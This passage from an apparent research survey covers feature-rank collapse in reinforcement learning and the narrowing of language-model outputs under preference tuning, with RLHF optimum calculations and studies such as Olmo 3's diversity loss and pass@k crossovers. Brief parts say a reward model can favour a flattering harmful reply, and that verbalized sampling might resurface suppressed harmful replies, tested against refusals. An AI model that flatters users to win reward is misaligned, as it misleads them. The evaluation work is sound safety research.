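Klein and colleagues say it is still unclear whether rank collapse drives plasticity loss or is a symptom of it. They suggest that in agents that learn to predict rewards, changing data and large prediction targets may make the gradients unstable, causing the weights to grow and producing both dead neurons and low rank. They leave feature rank off their list of recommended measurements because they expect the sizes of weights and gradients to show the problem more directly.

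Moalla and colleagues' results partly fit this view, since the pre-activations grew before the rank fell. But their two-situation example shows that very low rank is harmful whatever produced it, so low rank could begin as a symptom and become a cause once it is extreme.

Moderately low feature rank can be harmless. When Moalla and colleagues made the actor and critic share most of their layers, the highest feature ranks fell on Phoenix and NameThisGame, yet the agents collapsed less. On Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the same change made the rank collapse completely, and the score collapsed too. When they hid 90% of the rewards on Phoenix, sharing layers hurt the agents there instead of helping them.

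More recent correlational evidence is mixed. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), an agent learning several Atari games lost rank as its performance collapsed. In *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), nearly inactive ("dormant") neurons accumulated faster after 200 to 300 million steps, as scores declined. But *PRIME* (2026), which trained teams of simulated drones, found the highest effective rank in a PPO variant with about 40% of its neurons dormant, and the higher rank did not come with a better policy. The paper suggests that noisy activations had inflated the rank.

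Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for the survey's doubt in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. As a deliberate stress test, they trained SAC agents with unusually wide critics and no normalization. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, more than three quarters of the critic's neurons went dormant and its rank collapsed, yet the agent's score kept rising. On two other robots, some runs failed because the critic's reward predictions exploded. The share of dormant neurons early in training predicted these failures no better than chance. The growth rate of the reward predictions was a much better predictor. Given one run that would fail and one that would not, it identified the failing run 78% of the time on one robot and 98% on the other.

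In those experiments, the drop in rank after the start of learning predicted failure about as well as the growth in predictions did, but the two started at about the same time, so the drop may have been a side effect. Collapse also hurt the HalfCheetah agents, since those whose critics Bu and colleagues periodically reset ended with higher scores in all six paired runs.

Some collapses are harder to recover from. *Force without transmission* (2026) followed eight rank collapses in deep networks for 4,000 further training steps, and none recovered. Adding terms to the training objective to raise the rank didn't repair any of them while the original cause was still in place. Someone who finds a collapsed representation therefore can't assume either that the network will recover or that it is ruined.

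A single overall rank may also hide differences that matter for behavior. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, trained walking robots with PPO and measured the effective rank of how their actions respond to small changes in input. Two network designs had nearly the same overall rank, 9.77 and 9.85. But the first design's rank was 1.36 higher when most of the robot's feet were in the air than when most were on the ground, while the second's differed by 0.11. The first design produced about half as much joint jitter in simulation as the second.

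### Internal narrowing and output narrowing

A network can lose feature rank but keep its output variety, or the reverse, because feature rank depends on how its internal responses differ across inputs, while output variety is the range of responses it could give to a single input.

The collapsed Phoenix agents still produced varied actions after losing their internal variety. Their final layer, left with only its constants, gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every situation. This resulted in high entropy, the usual measure of how random a policy is. Someone monitoring entropy could have mistaken this almost random button-pressing for continued exploration.

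The healthy network in the table can also produce the reverse case. If its final layer gives 99.9% probability to a different action in each of the three situations, the network almost always takes the same action in any one situation, but its feature rank is still 3. Successful training should produce this result in a game with one right move per situation.

An evaluator therefore can't infer one kind of narrowing from the other. Sampling repeatedly from the same input measures how varied the outputs are. To check whether a network still distinguishes its inputs, the evaluator has to compare responses across inputs or examine the features.

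### Feature rank in language models

Moalla and colleagues studied small networks without normalization layers. Large language models have these layers, so the same collapse may not occur in them. Few studies have directly measured feature rank during post-training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed Tülu 3.1, an assistant with 8 billion parameters, through three stages. The effective rank of its features rose during fine-tuning on example answers and again during DPO, a form of preference tuning that learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

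Preference tuning often makes a model's responses to the same prompt more alike, so the rise in internal variety during DPO may be another case of internal and output variety moving in opposite directions. Both seem to have fallen during the reinforcement learning stage. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than its starting point did with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256, which suggests that it had lost some of its rarer solutions. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, and the post-training measurements come from one line of models.

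Their tests on base models also show a weakness of measures that count only the largest directions. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on science questions fell from 97% to 16% when they kept only the ten largest directions in its features, but stayed at 97% when they removed just those ten. A drop in the small directions could therefore matter a great deal but barely change a rank based on 99% of the variation.

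Other studies of post-training measure different things. *GRRR* (2026) finds that the effective rank of the weight matrices hardly changes, even when the resulting models behave differently. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a single direction in the weight changes made by reinforcement learning captures much of their effect on reasoning. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on examples moves internal structures associated with particular behaviors further than reinforcement learning does. These findings don't contradict Li and colleagues, because a small change in the weights can still change how the features vary across inputs.

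## Why preference tuning makes a model's answers more alike

Preference tuning, which trains a language model on judgments of which of two responses is better, tends to make the model's answers to the same question more alike. The main reason is that, at the settings developers usually choose, a model that fully optimizes the training objective will almost always give the preferred response, even when the preference for it is slight.

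### Early observations

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus described the effect in a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. "Mode collapse" means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. The post compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, often giving its next word a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more probability on 97 than on any other number.

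Raising the sampling temperature didn't make the answers much more varied. At 1.4 the answer about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before it became usefully varied. Changing the prompt sometimes worked better. When text-davinci-002 had to simulate a Python interpreter running a random-number command, its numbers were spread fairly evenly.

The post originally attributed these observations to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict human judgments and the language model then learns to score well on it. janus later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI did not use RLHF for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had said only that its method was "similar but slightly different" and used the same human feedback data. The observations are still valid, but they aren't evidence about RLHF.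 They suggest that some other kind of post-training has a similar effect.

The post also includes an anecdote about a model that did undergo training against a reward. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, recalled that a team there had accidentally overtrained a model to produce text with positive sentiment. The model ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it was given to continue.

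*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with ordinary fine-tuning on examples. The RLHF models did better on new inputs, especially those further from the training data, but their outputs were much less diverse.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, RLHF usually tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

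The reward is the reward model's score for a response, averaged over the new model's responses. The starting model is the model before preference tuning, usually after some fine-tuning on example answers. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the new model's responses. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and large if the new model often gives responses that the starting model rarely gave. β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.

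The best possible new model gives each response the probability

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of starting probability × exp(reward / β) over all responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, call the distribution on the right the target. Substituting it into the objective and rearranging gives

β × ln Z − β × KL(new model ‖ target)

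The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the new model equals the target.

This is the selection equation again, with exp(reward / β) as the fitness and Z as the average fitness. Halving β squares every response's fitness, which has the same effect as a second round of selection.

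DPO has the same optimum, although it uses no separate reward model. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, training matches a reward-weighted target only if it includes the KL penalty, and some reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers leaves the penalty out. Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and one network has to handle every prompt. The formula is therefore a more reliable guide to the direction of training than to the final probabilities.

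### Two synonyms and a harmful reply

The reward model usually learns its scores from pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry model. If raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose two versions of a sentence differ only in a synonym, start out equally likely, and raters prefer the first 60% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or ln 1.5. At the optimum, the first version is 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as the second. With β = 0.1 that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the favorite's share is 98.3%. With β = 0.05 it is 99.97%. Other preferences give the following shares:

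| Raters who prefer the favorite | Its share at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 69.0% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The model uses the two words in the same proportions as raters prefer them only when β = 1. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even if raters prefer one word only 51% of the time, the model uses it 98.2% of the time.

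The same calculation applies to harmful replies. Suppose a harmful reply starts with a probability of 1%, and its reward is 0.5 lower than that of every other reply. At β = 0.1, tuning divides its odds by exp(5), or about 148, and its probability falls to about 1 in 15,000. An evaluator who drew 300 replies would miss it 98% of the time.

A reward gap of 0.5 is small, since it means that raters prefer the safe reply only 62% of the time. Larger gaps can make the harmful reply negligible:

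| Reward gap | Raters who prefer the safe reply | Harmful reply at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 2 | 88% | 1 in 48 billion |

As in the selection equation, a response's probability never reaches zero if it starts above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but the guarantee is weak because it still allows a model to give one answer 99.9999% of the time.

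These reductions apply only to inputs on which the reward model scores the replies correctly. If it mistakenly scores the harmful reply 0.5 higher than the others, for example because that reply flatters the user, the reply's probability rises from 1% to 60% under the same formula. On kinds of input that training didn't cover, the result depends on how the network generalizes, which the formula doesn't describe.

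### Majority amplification

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) interpret the formula as a voting rule. If a fraction p of raters prefer a response, its optimal probability is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so an 80–20 split between two responses that started equally likely becomes roughly a million to one.

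They illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality. Suppose 55% of people favor a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the four answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal model picks the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time and education and job training about once in 25,000 answers.

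The same thing can happen to details that nobody considers important. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, it often reused the doctor's name and the relationship to the patient.

The KL penalty has two parts. One discourages responses that were improbable under the starting model, and the other rewards the new model for being varied. The standard objective weights both by β. As a remedy for lost diversity, Slocum and colleagues gave the second part its own, larger weight. This works like raising the temperature of whole responses, which keeps their order of probability intact. Ordinary temperature acts on one word at a time, so a single bad choice can ruin the rest of a sentence.

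In chat experiments, the method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO at higher temperatures, on every combination of three diversity and three quality measures. It also helped with hard mathematics when the model had many attempts, outperforming standard DPO by 10% on the hardest group of grade-school problems with 128 attempts each. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems because the most likely approach usually worked.

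This supports the claim that standard preference tuning suppresses useful alternatives. It is weaker evidence that rater disagreement is the cause, because a bonus for variety should increase variety no matter what reduced it.

### Objectives that specify a single peak

In the synonym example, one version had a higher reward, but even equal rewards don't guarantee variety, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They looked at what training would produce if it worked perfectly, and found that under common settings the optimal distribution of answers has a single peak, so better optimization or more data wouldn't make the answers more varied.

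This happens in two ways. When rewards differ, a small β turns a small gap in reward into a large gap in probability. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When rewards are equal, as when a program gives every correct answer a score of 1, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers doesn't change. If the starting model used one correct method 99 times as often as another, the optimal model does too, whatever the value of β.

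A rarer response can become as likely as a common one only if its reward is higher by the right amount. In one simulation, a common response had a reward of 0.75, and a response about one seventh as likely had a reward of 1. The optimum gives the two equal probability only when β is about 0.13. At higher β the common response is more likely, and at lower β the rarer one is. Keeping many good responses equally likely would require each reward to offset that response's starting probability, which ordinary rewards don't do.

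In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to output a random number, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model had favored.

That is more narrowing than their formula predicts. With equal rewards, the balance between 1 and 2 should have stayed where it began, and no run should have ended on 2. The collapse probably came from drift during training, as in Geodesic's toy model. The experiment still shows that the objective does nothing to protect variety.

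GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give rarer responses a bonus if they score above a threshold. The bonus exactly offsets their lower starting probability, so the optimal model produces all responses above the threshold with equal probability. With the bonus, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The results were more mixed when they trained a small chat model on open-ended requests. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 3.9 after standard training and 4.1 or 4.6 with the bonus, depending on the type of KL penalty. But by one measure, the answers still varied less in meaning than the starting model's, and no more than after standard training.

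Unlike Slocum and colleagues, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing the average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports this description, since raising β always moves the optimum back toward the starting model. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the standard penalty has only one setting, so a developer can't use it to increase variety without also holding the model closer to its starting point. The 2026 paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes common outcomes less rewarding, much as novelty search did for the maze robots.

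### Raters' taste for typical text

A third explanation concerns the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias, and they model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When responses are equally good, this power alone determines the result. For example, suppose three equally good jokes start at 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is four times β, the power is 5 and the first joke's share is 92%.

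The previous explanation predicts no change in the balance between jokes of equal quality. The bias shifts that balance by giving the highest reward to the joke that was already most common.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. These estimates use the average log-probability per word or word fragment, so they can't go directly into the exponent for whole responses. Some of the apparent bias could also be good judgment, because equally correct responses may differ in clarity, and clear writing may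 be more typical.

Typicality doesn't explain every case. It predicts that a tuned model's most common answers will also be the base model's most common answers, but janus found almost no relationship between the random numbers that text-davinci-002 and davinci gave most often.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a way to counter the narrowing without training. The user asks for several responses and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee with how likely each one is. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but when asked for a distribution it gives a typical distribution, which should be closer to the variety in the base model.

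In creative writing, verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity by how far apart the responses were in an embedding, a numerical representation of their meaning. They also tracked a 70-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, through its training. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4%. After the model was fine-tuned on examples and then trained with DPO, the poems it wrote for direct requests scored 10.8%, which is 23.8% of the base model's diversity. With verbalized sampling, it retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

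Much of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once, with or without probabilities:

| Measure, from Zhang and colleagues | One at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of jokes, as rated by people (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Variety of stories, as rated by people (1 to 4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Share of the valid answers found in 100 responses | 10% | 64% | 67% |
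| Divergence of dice rolls from a fair die (0 is perfect) | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |

Asking the model to state probabilities made a clear difference for stories but added little for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o was allowed to give up to 100 answers. It covered 92.8% of the valid answers when asked only for a list, and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities.

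Still, a tuned model retains a lot of variety that direct requests don't reveal. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the probabilities roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. This loss is milder than the one Huang and colleagues found in mathematics, where prompting became less and less able to recover the missing strategies.

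However, a varied list doesn't show a tester how often each item would appear in response to the original request. Asking for a list changes the output distribution, and each item also depends on the ones before it. A joke can appear in every list of five and still almost never appear when a user asks for one joke.

If preference tuning hid harmful replies rather than removing them, verbalized sampling might bring them back along with unusual jokes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 353 harmful prompts on six models. The models refused 98.2% of direct requests and between 97.5% and 97.9% of requests using the three versions of verbalized sampling. These differences are smaller than the spread in the results, and the varied responses included refusals in different words, such as legal warnings and ethical appeals. This is good evidence that asking for variety doesn't broadly undo refusals.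 But the test didn't sample each prompt thousands of times, so it can't rule out an increase in harmful replies that are rare on any given prompt.

### Narrowing as the purpose

Many developers would say preference tuning is supposed to narrow a model's range of answers. A base model imitates all kinds of text people write, including mistakes and bad advice. Suppose a user asks whether a used car is reliable, and the evidence makes it 80% likely that it is. A model that answered "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time would match the evidence, but "probably" would be a better answer every time.

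The formula supports much of this defense. If 80% of raters choose the right answer and the rest make a mistake, a model that gives the right answer 99.9999% of the time is better than one that gives it 80% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one dataset they used, and researchers attribute much of that to random error, which favoring the majority would average out. They got their best results with a moderate increase in variety, well short of matching the raters' preferences exactly. The same exponent that eliminates a synonym also makes a harmful reply rarer, so some loss of variety comes directly from making the model safer.

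The defense is weaker when users want variety. A reward model scores one response at a time, so it can score 97 above or below 42, but it can't reward choosing each number equally often. The formula also treats a 60–40 split the same way whether it reflects a safety judgment, careless rating or a taste for one synonym.

A loss of variety also does not show that harmful replies have become rarer. The model comes to favor one synonym because raters slightly prefer it, but a harmful reply becomes rarer only if the reward model scores it below the alternatives. With β = 0.1, a model could choose the same synonym 98.3% of the time and still give a harmful reply to another prompt 1% of the time, as often as before tuning, if the reward model scored that reply the same as the safe ones.

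## Olmo 3: where output diversity is lost between base model and assistant

Most developers release only the finished assistant, so outsiders can see that its outputs vary less than its base model's, but they can't tell which stage of post-training caused the loss. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with their training data and a copy of the model from the end of each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used these copies to measure output diversity after each stage.

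### Three lines from one base model

They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other twelve came from it along three lines of training:

- **Think** models reason step by step before they answer. The developers fine-tuned them on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied DPO and finally reinforcement learning.
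- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** models skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six of them, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summarizing, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring anything, so the results cover only the final answers.

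### What the diversity measures count

Their main measure is the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers to a prompt, computed from embeddings. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and 1 when they are unrelated. The Vendi score converts the similarities between the same answers into an effective number of different answers, by applying the effective rank formula to answers instead of features.

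If 16 answers split evenly between two unrelated forms, the average distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If fifteen take one form and one takes the other, the average distance falls to 0.125 and the Vendi score to 1.26.

Two other measures don't use embeddings. One counts distinct sequences of up to five words or word fragments, with a correction for length. The other uses a classifier to detect whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Its score is 0 if all the answers imply each other, 1 if they neither imply nor contradict each other, and more than 1 if they tend to contradict each other.

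On story writing, the measures disagree:

| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance in meaning | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of different stories, out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Variety of wording | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Logical disagreement | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The finished models' stories were more similar to one another than the base model's, though their wording was more varied. GPT-4.1-mini judged the finished models' stories better about 97% of the time.

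Across all 15 tasks, the average distance in meaning fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Think and Instruct values are about the same as in the example where fifteen of sixteen answers agree.

### The loss at each stage

The next table shows how much of the base model's average distance each stage removed or restored:

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
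|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Olmo 3 Think's loss of diversity happened during fine-tuning, while a large part of Instruct's happened during DPO. Both ended with about a third of the base model's diversity. On PRISM, a set of conversations that touch on contested values, both kept only 22%, though the measure doesn't show which viewpoints disappeared.

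The RL-Zero models stayed varied, but their ability improved much less than Think's. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% at the first attempt, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, and Think solved 93%. The RL-Zero models may have stayed so varied partly because training changed them less.

Earlier studies blamed particular training methods for the loss of variety. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), for example, blamed DPO in their work on story writing. Karouzos and colleagues instead point to the training data, because Think and Instruct went through the same methods in the same order but lost variety at different stages. They suggest that two related teachers write alike, so a model trained to imitate them learns a narrow range of outputs. Think therefore had little variety left to lose by the time DPO was applied, while Instruct still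 had plenty.

The comparison is seriously confounded because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. The 38% loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning. The first cut variety to 38% of the base level, and the second raised it to 62%. Since fine-tuning moved variety in both directions, this is good evidence against blaming fine-tuning as such. But it doesn't show what Instruct's data would have done to the base model, and fine-tuning on almost any new data might restore some variety to a model that has lost it.

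The two datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers, because Instruct's examples leave out the reasoning and include calls to software tools. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers, but they did not train two models that differed only in the number of teachers. Some results also run counter to the averages. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about format, Instruct had lost more variety than Think by the end of fine-tuning (51% against 45%).

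### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

Some of the lost variety was only variety in wrong answers. To separate this from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance between answers on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. The drop among correct answers shows that those answers became more alike, and the rest of the drop among all answers comes from having fewer wrong ones.

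On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base model's average distance between programs was 0.411 overall and 0.123 among correct ones. For the finished Instruct model, it was 0.093 overall and 0.091 among correct ones. The overall distance fell by 0.318 but the distance among correct programs fell by only 0.032, so about 90% of the lost variety was in wrong programs. This is the best evidence so far that narrowing can be an improvement.

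Other tasks look different. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83% of the loss on IFEval to narrowing among correct answers, but only 38% of the loss on MBPP, another set of programming problems. The scores they list for the finished models give higher shares:

| Task | Share of the loss among correct answers, as stated | Share calculated from the listed scores |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91% to 95% |
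| MBPP | 38% | 62% to 65% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

For MBPP, the Instruct scores put the part of the loss due to wrong programs at 38%, which is the figure reported for the other part, so the two may have been switched. Which part is larger determines whether the loss on MBPP was mostly improvement. A separate measure, which compares the structure of programs, supports the higher figure. Among correct programs, it fell on MBPP from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct, but barely changed on HumanEval.

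The split is only approximate. The second measurement counts a prompt only if at least two of 16 answers are correct, so problems that the base model almost always fails are excluded from its score but can still count in the finished models' scores. The base model's correct answers may therefore come from easier problems, which often have fewer solutions.

### One attempt and many attempts

Varied answers are useful when a user can try several times and check the results. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

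Suppose one model always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model scores higher with one attempt per problem (60% versus 5%), but the second scores higher with 64 attempts (96% versus 60%).

Olmo 3 shows a milder version of this. The base model's first-attempt score on GSM8K was 37 percentage points below Think's, but with 16 attempts every model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems. Choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, since Think's answers to each problem were nearly all the same. Of the two finished assistants, Think scored higher than Instruct on HumanEval with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% to 98.2%).

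In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had up to 256. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training did not extend the models' reasoning beyond what the base models could already do. Critics replied that the measure was misleading or that the training runs had been too short. One group released ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for longer.

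In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) began by testing whether base models' overtaking of their trained versions at larger numbers of attempts was statistically real. A trained model met the test if it was clearly ahead of its base model at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger number. Only one of nine public models tested with common limits on response length did so, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of comparisons. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had relied on.

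Length limits can distort the comparison because base models often write longer solutions. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments), one base model was cut off in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version, DeepScaleR, and those attempts counted as failures. The base model did not overtake DeepScaleR at that limit, but it did at 32,000 tokens.

Yang then tested four trained models at the longer limit, on 1,060 competition problems with overlaps with DeepScaleR's training data removed:

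| Trained model | Lead over base model, 1 attempt | Lead, 128 attempts | Clear overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL fell behind despite longer training. The larger models held up, possibly because of their size or how they were trained, so falling behind isn't inevitable. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that runs in which the model's randomness collapsed faster generally scored worse on tests, and they adjusted the training to slow the collapse.

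The average losses are small, but results on some individual problems changed greatly. The base model solved each of two problems from the same mathematics contest in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang traced the losses that appear when the model gets many attempts to 2% or 3% of problems, on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. The model still failed most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from, so its ability to solve them seems closer to lost than hidden.

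Training can also add abilities while it removes others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed a model with 7 billion parameters through 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average score on two mathematics tests changed as follows:

| | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
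|---|---|---|
| Solved with 1 attempt | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Solved with 256 attempts | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. The gains are probably smaller than they look, because 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2%, by the rule of three. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% would look unsolvable 28% of the time.

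Chen and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment. During training, their model attempts each problem eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, and the true success rate is about one in eight, the model is almost certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can hardly improve the 256-attempt score, but it can still make the model's solutions more alike. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed all eight times, its 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on the harder tests. They tested only models of about this size, on one training set.

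A one-attempt test can therefore mislead in both directions. It underestimates what a persistent user can get from a varied model. This would matter in a test of writing working attack code, because an attacker can run each attempt and keep the one that works. After reinforcement learning, a higher one-attempt score can also hide problems that the model can no longer solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the final score alongside the number of problems that the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves.

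### Whether prompting can bring variety back

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't repair the loss of diversity at inference time alone, meaning when the finished model is in use. Their main evidence is that, on most tasks, making the Think models skip their reasoning lowered the quality of the answers without making them much more varied.

On summaries of Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning raised the finished Think model's average distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. This contradicts the paper's statement that skipping the reasoning never restored diversity. But the summaries also got worse. GPT-4.1-mini preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38% with reasoning.

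Turning off reasoning is also an indirect way to get variety. Asking for variety directly, as verbalized sampling does, works better. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity across twelve topics and fifteen models. They were responding to an earlier study that tried one alternative way of sampling words, saw no benefit, and suggested that the remedy might have to come from training. They point out that the failure of one sampling method doesn't show whether changing the prompt would work. They did not settle whether the more varied responses were as good.

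Prompting may still leave a large gap in diversity between base and tuned models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on stories that began "Once upon a time", using three prompting methods: asking directly, having the model brainstorm ideas first, and requesting several different stories in one conversation. With all three, the tuned models' stories remained much less diverse than the base models'. Larger tuned models also tended to be less diverse than smaller ones.

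A good prompt can recover some of the variety in open-ended writing, though often not all of it, so the claim that nothing can be done at inference time is too strong. Recovery seems less likely in mathematics, since some problems stayed lost in Yang's experiment and Huang and colleagues found something similar.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Many of these findings depend on embeddings, which may not match what people mean by similar. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 measures covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses. The similarity of whole-response embeddings correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.61. Whole-response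 embedding similarity had no significant relationship with ratings of similarity in form.

They then asked how alike 18 current models are. Each measure gives three average distances: between responses from the same model to the same prompt (within), between responses from different models to the same prompt (between), and between random responses to any prompts (random). They combined these into one score:

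(random − between) / (random − within)

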